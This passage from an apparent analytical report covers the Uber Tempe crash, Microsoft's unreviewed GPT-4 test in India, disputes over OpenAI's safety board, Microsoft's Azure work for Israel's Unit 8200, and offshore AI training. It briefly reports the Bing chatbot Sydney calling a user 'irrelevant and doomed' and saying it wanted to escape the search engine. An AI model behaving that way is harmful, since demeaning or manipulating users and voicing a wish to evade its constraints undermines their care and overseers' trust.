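Stricter review might have helped if it had covered the operators. In July 2018 Pennsylvania, influenced by the crash, published guidance asking developers who test above 25 mph to use a second operator or give a single operator enhanced training. The state also asks how they will deal with inattention. Uber's Tempe tests, at up to 45 mph with one poorly monitored operator, would have raised both issues.

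A safety department inside Uber could have raised them too, and it would have kept its authority over the tests in Arizona. But Uber had no internal reviewer when it moved the tests out of the California regulator's reach.

### What changed at Uber, and who faced charges

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed testing in December 2018 on a one-mile loop near its Pittsburgh headquarters, at no more than 25 mph and with two people in each car. By then Pennsylvania was offering a voluntary permit, and Uber applied for one, although it had earlier left California over a compulsory permit.

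Engineers removed the one-second pause, let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften an impact, and kept Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The software now kept an object's history when it reclassified the object, and it allowed for jaywalking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. When operators looked away for several seconds, a new camera system alerted them and notified their supervisors.

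Uber also set up a safety department independent of the engineers and let any employee ask for a halt to testing. The NTSB judged that these changes had begun to address the problems. Most of the changes were to Uber's own organization, and Uber could have made them in Arizona in 2016 without any change in state law.

An Arizona prosecutor found no basis in 2019 for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide in 2020, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had broken a clear rule against using a phone, but she had no say in where Uber tested, how its software braked or how many people sat in the car.

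### California, Arizona and Texas in 2026

When the NTSB reported in 2019, the federal government had set no safety standards for automated driving, and 21 states had no rules on testing. The three states below have all passed laws or issued new rules since then, but their rules still differ widely.

California added to its requirements in April 2026. Under the new rules, a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before applying to operate commercially. Each stage of testing requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe, and report events such as hard braking and system failures. The DMV can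 limit a fleet's size, speed or area without banning it outright. The rules also loosen one restriction by allowing heavy self-driving trucks in California for the first time. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's utilities commission, whose requirements are unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

Arizona still relies largely on companies' own assurances. A 2021 law, summarized in the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2813*, lets anyone with a driver's license operate an autonomous car if they can take over when needed. To operate cars without a driver, a company must submit a plan for dealing with the police and certify that its vehicles meet certain standards. Cities and counties may not add their own requirements.

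A company testing with a safety driver in Arizona fills in a form affirming that it complies with the law, and the state promises to respond within 24 to 48 hours, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating with Driver*. Tesla gained approval this way in September 2025, according to ABC15's *Tesla gains ADOT approval to test autonomous vehicles in Arizona*. This is more than Uber had to do, but much less than the expert review the NTSB recommended.

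On May 28, 2026, Texas began enforcing its first authorization requirement for automated vehicles, which covers only commercial trips without a human driver. Companies declare that their vehicles can obey traffic laws, have a recording device and can reach a safe state if the system fails. The authorization is free and never expires, but the state can suspend or restrict it if a vehicle endangers the public, according to the Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*. A company that repeated Uber's 2016 trial today, with a person behind the wheel, would need a permit in California and a signed form in Arizona, but it would not need the Texas authorization.

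## Microsoft's test of GPT-4 in India and the joint safety board

Microsoft and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had an internal safety reviewer, which Uber lacked. A joint panel called the Deployment Safety Board covered their most advanced models. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on Bing search users in India before the board had reviewed the test. The following year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a senior colleague that another new model did not need the board's review. She later testified that the reason he gave was untrue.

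Microsoft and OpenAI are separate companies, but they had agreed that a single joint safety board would review the models they shared. Bing therefore resembled a subsidiary in a corporate group, where a product team could run the same model away from the people meant to check it.

Much of the evidence comes from a 2024 lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor. Musk accused OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, several former insiders testified about safety reviews. Musk's lawyers wanted Altman to look dishonest, which probably shaped their questions.

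### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft (2023) described the safety board in a paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The two companies set up its processes in 2021, before any law required them to. They agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its use in another product. For each review, the companies' teams documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including the results of deliberate attacks by testers. Microsoft then ran a second review of the finished product, with its filters and other safeguards.

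It is unclear what the thresholds were or who sat on the safety board. The board's early work may have been fairly informal. Helen Toner, then an OpenAI director, said in a deposition that its methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, as Lopatto (2026) reported from the trial.

A product team could also argue under the rule that a trial on a small share of users in one country is not a first release. People at OpenAI evidently thought the India test needed a review, since one of them called it a "breach", but the published description doesn't make clear whether it did.

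### What users in India saw

A Microsoft spokesperson told Semafor that the company began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using earlier models (*Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*). Sydney was the chatbot's code name. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* reports that the tests were public by November 2022 and that users were already having problems.

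One user wrote on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot had called her "irrelevant and doomed" and told her she was wasting her time. Another wanted Microsoft to remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative who replied seemed not to know what the users were talking about and asked whether this was a Bing issue.

Microsoft launched the chatbot to a limited group of users in February 2023. Within days it told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine (Fortune, 2023). Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, wrote that Sydney had run in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

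The most obvious harm from the India test was that Microsoft missed this warning. It had tried its chatbot on real users, and some of them had described the problem that later embarrassed the company, but the executive responsible did not know. However, an older model could have written some or all of the replies they complained about, because Microsoft mixed GPT-4's results into an existing service.

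### A denial and its reversal

The missing review became public in June 2024, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently resigned as a governance researcher at OpenAI, described it to Roose. Some OpenAI employees believed that Microsoft had quietly put the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing in India, and Kokotajlo had heard that the safety board had not approved it. He said the board learned of the release through reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

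Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, denied this, saying that the India tests had not used any OpenAI model and that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved Microsoft's first release based on GPT-4, in early 2023. NZ Herald published the story with his denial. For a while, the denial cast doubt on the claim. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said that readers hoping for dramatic allegations would be disappointed, and noted that Microsoft denied Kokotajlo's only specific complaint.

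Microsoft reversed itself after the story appeared. In the updated story, which JL (2024) reposted, Shaw said that "after more research" the company had found "a small flight that mixed in results from an early version" of GPT-4. A flight is a trial on a fraction of users. Shaw added that the safety board had not reviewed the tests beforehand but approved them later.

If the first denial was an honest mistake, Microsoft's press office had no quick way to find out which model had run in which country about a year and a half earlier. It could have looked this up in an AI register, a central list of an organization's AI systems with their locations and approvals. Microsoft also later revised its first findings about its Israeli business. Shaw's mention of a "predecessor" is puzzling because Microsoft dates the joint process to 2021. The panel may have changed its name or its members in between.

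Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's team preparing for highly capable AI, confirmed under oath in 2026 that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India before the safety board evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Campbell did not think the model was very dangerous, but she was concerned that OpenAI needed to establish reliable habits before its models became more powerful. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", the company's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. That comparison is a fair point against Musk, but it does not bear on whether the review took place.

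### How OpenAI's directors found out

At the time, a nonprofit's directors oversaw OpenAI's business and could dismiss its chief executive. In December 2022, Altman told them that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one of them, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes reporting by the journalist Keach Hagey.

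The directors heard about the test in India by chance, when an employee took Tasha McCauley, another director, aside as she left the December meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" there. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported this in the New Yorker in April 2026, in an investigation that thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #16*. Jacob Hilton, an OpenAI researcher in 2022, told the reporters that "it just was kind of completely ignored". It is not clear when Altman learned of the test.

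The India test was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to fire Altman in November 2023, TechCrunch reports. He returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft supported him. McCauley testified that the directors had not trusted the information they received enough to make informed decisions. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she also testified that they increasingly doubted whether they were meaningfully overseeing the business.

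Some parts of the India story have much better support than others.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Bing ran an early GPT-4 in India before the safety board reviewed the test | Microsoft's second statement and Campbell's sworn testimony |
| Indian users complained about the chatbot before its launch | Their own forum posts |
| GPT-4 wrote the replies they complained about | Unproven |
| The safety board approved the test afterwards | Microsoft's statement |
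| The safety board knew of the test and let the wider rollout go ahead | Kokotajlo's account to a newspaper |
| An employee told McCauley about the "breach" | The New Yorker, without naming the employee |
| Altman had not told the directors | The New Yorker and Hagey's reporting |

### The dispute over GPT-4 Turbo

In 2023 OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-4 Turbo, an updated version of GPT-4. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, later said in a video deposition that Altman had told her the legal department saw no need for the safety board to review a new model. When a lawyer asked whether, as she understood it, Altman was telling the truth, she answered no (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). The court played the recording in May 2026.

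Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, then the company's general counsel, whose account differed from Altman's. She made sure the model went through the safety board anyway, according to TokenFeed's *The CEO of the AI safety company allegedly lied about AI safety*. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports her broader complaint that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite".

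Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, also described the exchange in the memos he sent to fellow directors before they fired Altman. When Murati asked Kwon on Slack, an office messaging service, about the supposed exemption, he replied that he was confused about where Altman had got that impression. According to *Ilya Sutskever's OpenAI deposition* (2025), Sutskever got his screenshots about the dispute from Murati and never checked her material with anyone else, so the memos are not a second independent source.

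Kwon's message is the strongest evidence, since he wrote it at the time and had no obvious reason to contradict his chief executive. It suggests that the legal department had given no such ruling, but it doesn't show why Altman thought or said otherwise. He may have misunderstood a remark by one of the lawyers, and Murati's answer in court was about whether the statement was true as she understood it.

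An OpenAI representative has called the matter "not a big deal". Altman also testified, but it is unclear whether he has answered Murati on this matter. Some coverage of the trial also places the GPT-4 Turbo dispute in India, probably by mistake, because the India test took place in 2022 and GPT-4 Turbo came a year later.

### Two ways around a reviewer

Microsoft launched its GPT-4 test in India, far from the joint safety board, and the board found out afterwards. Nobody is known to have decided that the test was exempt from review. In the case of GPT-4 Turbo, the model had not yet launched and was not being moved, but a ruling that no review was necessary would have removed the board from the process.

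A launch in a distant market leaves many traces, such as server logs and angry forum posts. But the people who see them, like the puzzled representative on Microsoft's forum, may not know that a review was due. An exemption that one executive passes on to another in conversation may leave no trace, but it is easy to check. Murati exposed the problem with a single message, whereas nobody at OpenAI could have sent such a message about India without knowing that the test existed.

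Seeking an exemption can also be a form of forum shopping. A company's lawyers and its safety reviewers answer different questions, and a lawyer might correctly advise that no law requires a review when the company's own policy does. An executive who wants to avoid the review would therefore rather ask the lawyers. The remedy is to let only the safety board decide, in writing, what falls outside its authority.

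In the payoff model, a product team has more to gain from skipping a review than from finding a lenient reviewer. In the earlier illustration, a unit expected 60 from a project reviewed at home and 78 from one moved to a laxer office. If it can skip review in a market where it already runs tests, it faces no refusal, review cost or moving cost, so it gets the full 100. Home review would then be the better choice only if the expected penalty for skipping were more than 40. After the India test, the safety board gave its approval instead of a penalty. A reviewer asked late is also less likely to refuse, since refusing then means switching off something already running.

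### Was India chosen for its weak supervision?

The best evidence that India was an ordinary test market is that Microsoft started its chat tests there in late 2020, before it and OpenAI had set up the safety board's processes. Microsoft therefore can't originally have picked India to escape the board. Parakhin also said that Sydney ran in several markets, which would make India one test site among others. India has many English-speaking internet users, which gives Microsoft a good commercial reason to try an English-language chatbot there.

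The history explains why Microsoft was testing chatbots in India, but not why it put GPT-4 into those tests without waiting for a review. Once a test is running, a team can change the underlying model without appearing to launch anything, and a mistake in India was less likely to reach the American press than one in Seattle. Semafor noted in 2023 that Microsoft did not initially disclose that it had tested the chatbot in India. But companies normally keep unreleased models secret, and secrecy would have been just as useful against competitors.

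Microsoft's motive for choosing India is unknown, but internal records could reveal it. If Microsoft ran the early GPT-4 in several countries at once, including the United States, the choice of India probably had little to do with supervision. If a team first proposed an American test and was told to wait for the safety board, the case for arbitrage would be strong. The board's rules are not known to have been weaker for India, so the test looks more like a skipped review than a move to a more lenient reviewer. It would still count as internal arbitrage if the team chose India because it expected nobody to enforce the review requirement there.

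### What the safety board lacked

The safety board evidently had no technical means of stopping Bing's engineers from giving users a model it hadn't approved. One solution would be to require a digital key from the reviewers before the servers can run a new model for anyone outside the company. This check would apply in every country and to every test, however small, so nobody would have to decide whether a flight counts as a release.

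The joint safety board also had little practical authority over Microsoft's product teams. OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of rushing a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 into Bing, and Microsoft went ahead, according to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. A joint panel can settle such a disagreement only if both companies have agreed in advance to be bound by its refusal. Microsoft's description of reviews before release suggests that they had agreed to this, but its own team did not wait for a review before testing GPT-4 in India.

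OpenAI's directors also got no automatic notice of missed reviews. They depended on Altman to tell them whether his own company was complying, and when he left something out, they had to rely on an employee who happened to speak up. With a copy of every decision and a list of all models in use outside the company, they could have spotted the missing approval themselves, and Toner would not have had to ask for the paperwork on GPT-4's new features.

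David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, testified that if something needs a safety review, "it needs to happen". Reviewers are there to find out how risky a model is before users do. If a company lets product teams decide which models are harmless enough to skip review, the people trying to launch a product are doing the reviewers' job. That is a problem even if skipping the review did little harm in this case, where even Campbell thought the model was not very risky.

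### Release reviews since then

In December 2023, a month after Altman's return, OpenAI published a plan under which a new Safety Advisory Group sends its reports to managers and directors at the same time, ETV Bharat reported. This partly fixes the problem of notifying directors, at least for models that reach the group. The chief executive appoints the group's members and can overrule them, and the directors can overrule the chief executive, according to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*.

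In September 2024 OpenAI gave a committee of its directors the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed, according to its *Update on safety and security practices*. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. Altman had left it, which gave it more independence from management. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the committee could "request delays of model releases", a slightly weaker phrase than the one OpenAI uses. He said the committee would keep its powers under the agreements OpenAI had just reached with state officials over its corporate restructuring. He declined to say whether it had ever held back or changed a release, so outsiders can't judge how often it uses those powers.

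TechCrunch reports that by May 2026 OpenAI was also publishing evaluations of its models and a safety framework. These let outsiders see some of what the company tested before a launch, but they would be less helpful for a small, unannounced trial in another company's product.

According to Microsoft's 2023 description, its own staff review each product after the joint review and before release. Specialists in each product group work with a central Office of Responsible AI, and a council of senior leaders makes the hardest decisions. Microsoft was also setting up a process for a team independent of the developers to simulate attacks on high-risk products that generate text or images. It is unclear how much of this arrangement remains in 2026, or whether the joint safety board still meets. The directors who can delay an OpenAI launch are publicly known, but it is much harder to tell who, if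 anyone, could stop Microsoft from testing a shared model in a single country first.

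## Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary and military use of Azure

Microsoft has also had trouble finding out what an Israeli military customer was doing with its cloud service, Azure. In May 2025 the company said a review had found no evidence of misuse. Four months later, after a press investigation and a second review, it cut off some of the storage and AI services it sold to Israel's defense ministry. The ministry's usual contact was Microsoft Israel, the local sales and marketing subsidiary. Headquarters set the rules on acceptable use but apparently relied in part on staff in Israel to tell it whether the ministry was following them.

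### The archive in the Netherlands

Unit 8200 is an Israeli military intelligence unit that intercepts communications. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* reported that the unit kept recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank in a separate, customized area of Azure. The magazine worked with the Guardian and the Israeli outlet Local Call. They relied on internal Microsoft documents leaked to the Guardian and on 11 sources at Microsoft and in Israeli intelligence.

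The documents suggest that Microsoft's Dutch servers held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data in July 2025, with smaller amounts in Ireland and Israel. The reporters equated this with about 200 million hours of audio. Both figures are uncertain measures of the archive. Dozens of Israeli army units buy cloud services from Microsoft, so some of the data may have belonged to other units. The conversion to hours also assumes that all the data was audio at roughly the quality of an ordinary music file, but phone calls can take up far less space.

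Unit 8200's own servers could store the calls of only tens of thousands of people it called suspects. Sources said the unit aimed to use Azure to store "a million calls an hour". That is too many for people to listen to, so such an archive is useful mainly with software that can search it. Microsoft has confirmed selling the ministry AI services, including translation, but has not revealed which ones the unit used on the recordings.

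Three intelligence sources told +972 that the unit had used the archive to plan lethal airstrikes in Gaza, and that the archive often served as a basis for arrests in the West Bank. Others said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. The army replied that it operates within international law. The army later denied working with Microsoft on storing or processing data, which is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's findings the following month.

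### Two reviews in 2025

In its May statement, Microsoft (2025) said it had interviewed dozens of employees, read documents and hired an outside firm. It said it had found no evidence that anyone had used Azure or its AI services to harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms. Employees had been protesting for months. According to Fortune, the Associated Press had reported that the military's use of commercial AI products rose nearly 200-fold after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023.

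Microsoft said it could not see software on a customer's own machines or the government cloud that other companies run for Israel. But the reported archive was on Microsoft's own servers, and Microsoft was charging for the storage.

The May finding apparently rested on assurances from Microsoft's staff in Israel, according to Arab News's summary of the Guardian's reporting. By August, senior executives in the United States had begun to doubt those assurances and wondered whether some employees had felt more loyal to their country than to the company and had withheld information. The executives are anonymous, and they had an obvious reason to suspect others because the affair had embarrassed headquarters.

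On August 15, nine days after the Guardian published its story, Microsoft announced a second review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct it. On September 25, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting "elements" of the reporting. The evidence concerned the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled specific storage and AI subscriptions but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. According to Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, Covington later completed its investigation without changing its factual findings.

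### What the reviewers could not see

The reviewers worked from financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Neither Microsoft nor its lawyers opened the ministry's files. Microsoft says it does not look at customers' content in this type of investigation. Smith defended this policy as both a matter of principle and good business, since customers need to trust a company that stores their sensitive files.

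| What headquarters might want to know | Where it could look |
|---|---|
| How much the ministry stored, and in which country | Microsoft's usage and billing records |
| Which AI services the ministry bought | Microsoft's usage and billing records |
| What Microsoft's staff knew or suspected | Emails, messages and interviews |
| What the files contained | The files, which Microsoft does not open |
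| What the military did with them | The military, or staff who worked alongside it |

Business records can show that the ministry rented a great deal of storage in the Netherlands, but not whether the storage held phone calls, whose calls they were or whether an officer used one to choose a target, unless someone at Microsoft wrote that down. The Decoder points out that nobody examined the contents. The May finding of "no evidence" of harm is therefore much less reassuring than it sounds, because much of the relevant evidence would have been in files that Microsoft doesn't read. For the same reason, Microsoft can't be sure how the subscriptions it left running are being used.

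Smith acknowledged part of the problem when he thanked the Guardian, whose outside sources had information that Microsoft could not get. But a provider that refuses to read a customer's files can still ask the customer to explain how it uses the service. Microsoft eventually did so, giving the ministry a chance to show that its use of the disabled services had complied with the terms. This puts the burden of proof on the customer, which knows how it uses the service, and Microsoft could have done it before the project began.

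### The shake-up at Microsoft Israel

In May 2026 Microsoft Israel announced that its country manager, Alon Haimovich, was leaving after four years. Only press reports connect his departure to the Azure affair. Microsoft doesn't mention the departure in its final summary, and it declined to respond to the most detailed account, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy*.

According to Globes, a team from Microsoft had come to Israel some weeks earlier to examine the subsidiary's sales to the defense ministry. The team summoned Haimovich over a claim that local managers had not been fully open about how the ministry used Microsoft's systems. The investigation also covered military units other than Unit 8200. Ynet's *What is happening at Microsoft Israel?* likewise attributes Haimovich's exit to the findings of a review.

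Several other managers also left. Globes says they worked in the subsidiary's governance department, but JNS says they worked in its government division. Governance managers would probably have been checking the subsidiary's conduct, while managers in the government division were more likely selling to the ministry.

Microsoft Israel used to report to regional managers in Dubai. Globes reports that Microsoft France has taken over managing the subsidiary until the company appoints a new country manager. The French managers may well pay closer attention, but they have no more right to Israeli military secrets than their colleagues in Dubai had.

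### Microsoft's planned changes

In its June 2026 summary, Microsoft listed five areas where it would improve its procedures, partly on Covington's advice. It didn't say which failure each change would address, though in most cases this is fairly easy to guess.

Microsoft is strengthening the human rights review it conducts before signing national security contracts. Unit 8200 had reportedly told the company it intended to move up to 70 percent of its data to Azure, including secret and top secret material. That plan gave Microsoft good reason to ask detailed questions at the start.

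Microsoft describes its dealings with the ministry as a "standard commercial relationship". After the October 7 attack, it also gave the Israeli government emergency help outside the standard terms to rescue hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. The company could therefore supervise this customer closely when it treated a request as special. It seems to have scrutinized use under the ordinary contract less, even though its engineers had reportedly tailored part of Azure for an intelligence agency.

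A review before signing can't anticipate every change in how a customer will use the service. An intelligence officer told +972 that the army became more interested in storing surveillance data from Gaza in the cloud as it came to expect long-term control there. Microsoft now plans periodic reviews that consider new events and changes in the scope of the work, which would have given Microsoft a reason to reassess the work when the war began.

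The company is also giving employees more guidance on how its rules apply in practice and when to escalate a question. An engineer may know that a customer is storing huge numbers of audio files without realizing that this could break a rule against mass surveillance.

Employees who see a problem can report it, anonymously if they wish, through a new section of Microsoft's internal reporting site. Some had already been raising their concerns in public. One engineer interrupted a speech by the chief executive, Satya Nadella, in May 2025, which suggests that the earlier channels had not satisfied everyone.

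### Security clearances as a barrier to reporting

The remaining change concerns security clearances in certain countries outside the United States. A clearance is a government's permission to handle its secrets, and the holder generally accepts a legal duty to share them only with people that government has authorized. An Israeli employee who describes a classified project to a manager near Seattle may therefore be breaking the law, since the manager is unlikely to have an Israeli clearance.

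In most subsidiaries, headquarters can demand an explanation from local staff and fire them if they hide something. But when staff hold security clearances, the customer has a say in what they may tell their employer. Staff who can recognize a forbidden use may therefore be unable to report it, so those with the authority to stop it may not find out.

Microsoft says that employees need clear guidance on clearances and that it must communicate clearly with governments. It doesn't say that a clearance stopped anyone from reporting the archive, and it doesn't name Israel in this part of its summary. Still, the priority it gives clearances after an investigation into Israeli military contracts suggests that they caused some difficulty there.

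They could easily have distorted the May 2025 review. Suppose investigators interview 40 employees. Thirty know nothing about the project and truthfully say they have seen no misuse. The other ten work on it and say they can't discuss it. The investigators could accurately report that the interviews produced no evidence of misuse, even though nobody who knew about the project had answered. A careful reviewer would report the ten refusals as missing evidence. Microsoft hasn't published how many of the people it actually interviewed held clearances or declined to answer.

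A security clearance may require an employee to keep quiet, but not to give false assurances. An employee who says "I can't discuss that" protects the secret and also warns headquarters that there is something to look into. Sometimes even a project's existence is secret, but that seems not to have been the case here, because Microsoft told +972 that its work with Unit 8200 was not a "secret" project. If local staff knew about the archive and told headquarters that the ministry was following the rules, their clearances would not excuse them.

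The new anonymous reporting channel doesn't solve the problem. Microsoft promises not to retaliate against people who use it, but it can't protect them from prosecution by their own government. Their reports would also probably go to people without the right clearance.

Microsoft would do better to deal with clearances before signing a contract. It could ask the ministry to agree in writing that local staff may always tell headquarters a few facts, such as which unit is the customer, what type of data it will store, in which country, and which AI services it will use. If the ministry refused even that, headquarters could turn down the work.

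Microsoft could also appoint a reviewer with a security clearance to inspect the project and tell headquarters only whether it complied with the terms. The reviewer would need to be independent of the local sales office and, to some extent, of the military. Independence from the military may be hard to arrange when the government decides whom to clear. One of +972's intelligence sources said that some of the Microsoft engineers on the project were former members of Unit 8200 and that this made the collaboration "much easier".

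Microsoft can run some checks without anyone who holds a clearance. The second review found evidence of the Dutch storage in Microsoft's own business records, which the company could have examined at any time. Microsoft could, for example, set up an automatic alert to headquarters when a military customer's storage in one country passes a set size. The alert wouldn't reveal what the files were, but it would give headquarters a reason to ask about them.

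### Did the subsidiary conceal it, or did headquarters not ask?

The evidence of concealment comes from the assurances that local staff reportedly gave in May 2025 and the investigation that preceded Haimovich's exit. An intelligence source also told +972 that the subsidiary's executives got clearer indications of the project's purpose than the headquarters documents contain. The military wasn't supposed to tell them exactly what it was storing, but they knew it had run out of server space and the files were audio. The source said "you don't have to be a genius to figure it out". Nearly all of this comes from anonymous sources, and neither Haimovich's account nor the investigators' report is public.

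The case against headquarters begins with a November 2021 meeting there between Nadella and Unit 8200's commander, Yossi Sariel. According to the leaked documents, Nadella called the partnership "critical" and promised resources for it. Microsoft engineers were soon in daily contact with the unit. In 2023 the company estimated the partnership would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars over five years.

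Microsoft disputes much of this. It says that Nadella attended the meeting for only ten minutes and that his one later contact with Sariel was a condolence card Sariel sent after the death of Nadella's son. It also says that the meeting was about cybersecurity, that the unit wanted to test how well Azure protected data, and that nobody at Microsoft knew of any surveillance of civilians. The documents that summarize the meeting don't mention Palestinians, which is consistent with Microsoft's account but equally consistent with its executives never having asked what an eavesdropping agency wanted to store.

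The two explanations are compatible, but the evidence that headquarters failed to ask is stronger. If the leaked documents are accurate, senior executives knew who the customer was and that it planned to bring over most of its data. That was reason enough for a careful review, even without a warning from staff in Israel. Haimovich became country manager only in about 2022, so he inherited the partnership. Local staff may still have misled headquarters in 2025, when it did ask.

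Neither explanation makes this a clear case of internal arbitrage. Microsoft's Israeli office presumably handled the account because the customer was Israeli, and there is no evidence that anyone gave it the work to avoid reviewers at headquarters. Weak supervision may have allowed the military use to continue for years, but it doesn't seem to have determined who ran the project.

### The legal risk of storing the data in Europe

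The recordings also did not move to a place with laxer laws. Israeli officials worried that they would be more exposed to lawsuits abroad than at home. In 2022 the Justice Ministry warned that French and German laws required companies to check their supply chains for human rights violations, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. It said such laws could lead to orders restricting services to Israel. Officials also feared that courts might force cloud companies to hand over the data.

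Unit 8200 went ahead anyway. Sources said the archive was too large for military servers alone, although one thought buying more servers would have been much cheaper. Globes links the ministry's use of Microsoft's European servers to Microsoft's failure to win Nimbus, the Israeli government's main cloud contract. Amazon and Google won that contract and had promised to set up data centers in Israel.

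A customer's choice of cloud region, the named location of the data centers it uses, can make foreign law apply to its data. The EU's GDPR can apply to a company's data processing in Europe even when the people whose data is processed live in Gaza. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked Ireland's data protection regulator to investigate Microsoft over the Israeli military's data. The regulator said it was assessing the complaint, but it is unclear whether the regulator has gone further.

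On December 7, 2026, two other groups, The Rights Forum and Ekō, asked the Dutch regulator to act over a different Israeli system, an app called Al-Munasseq that Palestinians must use to get permits to travel for work, family visits or medical care. Permit holders have to use a selfie and their phone's location to prove they have returned to the West Bank. Joop's *Israëlische apartheids-app voor Palestijnen draait op Nederlandse Microsoft-servers* reports that Amnesty International examined evidence from a Microsoft whistleblower and confirmed that important functions of the app run on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands.

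The groups also warn that the app's permissions could allow round-the-clock tracking, which they present as a risk rather than a proven use, according to Federalna's *Grupe za ljudska prava optužuju Microsoft da omogućava izraelski nadzor Palestinaca* (2026). Microsoft replied that it took the allegations seriously and would answer the regulator's questions, but that for privacy reasons it does not monitor what customers run. More than a year after it cut off Unit 8200, Microsoft was still relying on customers to follow its terms, and the detailed evidence had again come from a whistleblower.

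### After the cut-off

Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Unit 8200 planned to move the recordings to Amazon's cloud, as CBS News reported. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions. The transfer has not been confirmed, but Globes cites estimates that by May 2026 Israeli defense units had moved a significant part of their cloud systems to Amazon and Google.

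Globes also reports a belief that those companies' contracts give the Israeli government more freedom to collect data and are harder for the companies to cancel. If so, moving the archive to Amazon would resemble regulatory arbitrage more closely than anything Microsoft did, because the customer would be taking the same use to a provider with weaker restrictions after a refusal. But the customer would be choosing among separate companies, and no internal control at Microsoft could prevent that. Microsoft can keep such an archive off its own servers, but that doesn't help the people whose calls it contains if another provider accepts it.

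Military officials said that Unit 8200 had backed up its data in advance and lost nothing, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services*. A criminal case in the United States casts some doubt on this. Prosecutors accuse a man from Gaza of taking part in the October 7 attack, and the evidence includes six recorded phone calls. Israel's domestic security agency, the Shin Bet, told the FBI that Israeli authorities had been unable to access the original recordings since September 2025 because Microsoft had blocked the service that held them. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* reported this in October 2026, based on court filings.

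The defendant has asked the court to stop the authentication of the copies. The originals may still exist, and the court has not ruled the copies inadmissible. If the filings are accurate, though, cutting off the service disrupted a prosecution as well as the surveillance. Microsoft could probably have avoided that by refusing the project at the start, because the Israeli agencies would then have had to keep the originals somewhere else.

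## Chinese companies' overseas units, rented chips and access to Claude

In both Microsoft cases, the people responsible for oversight learned late what a distant team or subsidiary was doing. At Alibaba and ByteDance, two of China's largest technology companies, the parent companies themselves organized the move of AI work abroad. Since 2025 they have trained models in Southeast Asia to get around American limits on chips. An AI register would not have stopped them, because the managers reading it would have wanted the move to happen. Only outsiders could stop it, and their rules relied on different connecting factors.

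American export controls depended mainly on where a chip was shipped, while Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, considers who owns the customer. In 2026 the American bank Goldman Sachs cut off access to Claude for some of its employees because of where they worked.

### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

The United States banned exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China in 2022 and has revised the limits several times since. In April 2025 it moved to restrict the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Chinese companies then steadily increased their training abroad, according to *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times and based on two people with direct knowledge. Alibaba and ByteDance were among the companies training their latest large language models in data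 centers abroad. Chinese companies typically leased data centers that non-Chinese companies owned and operated.

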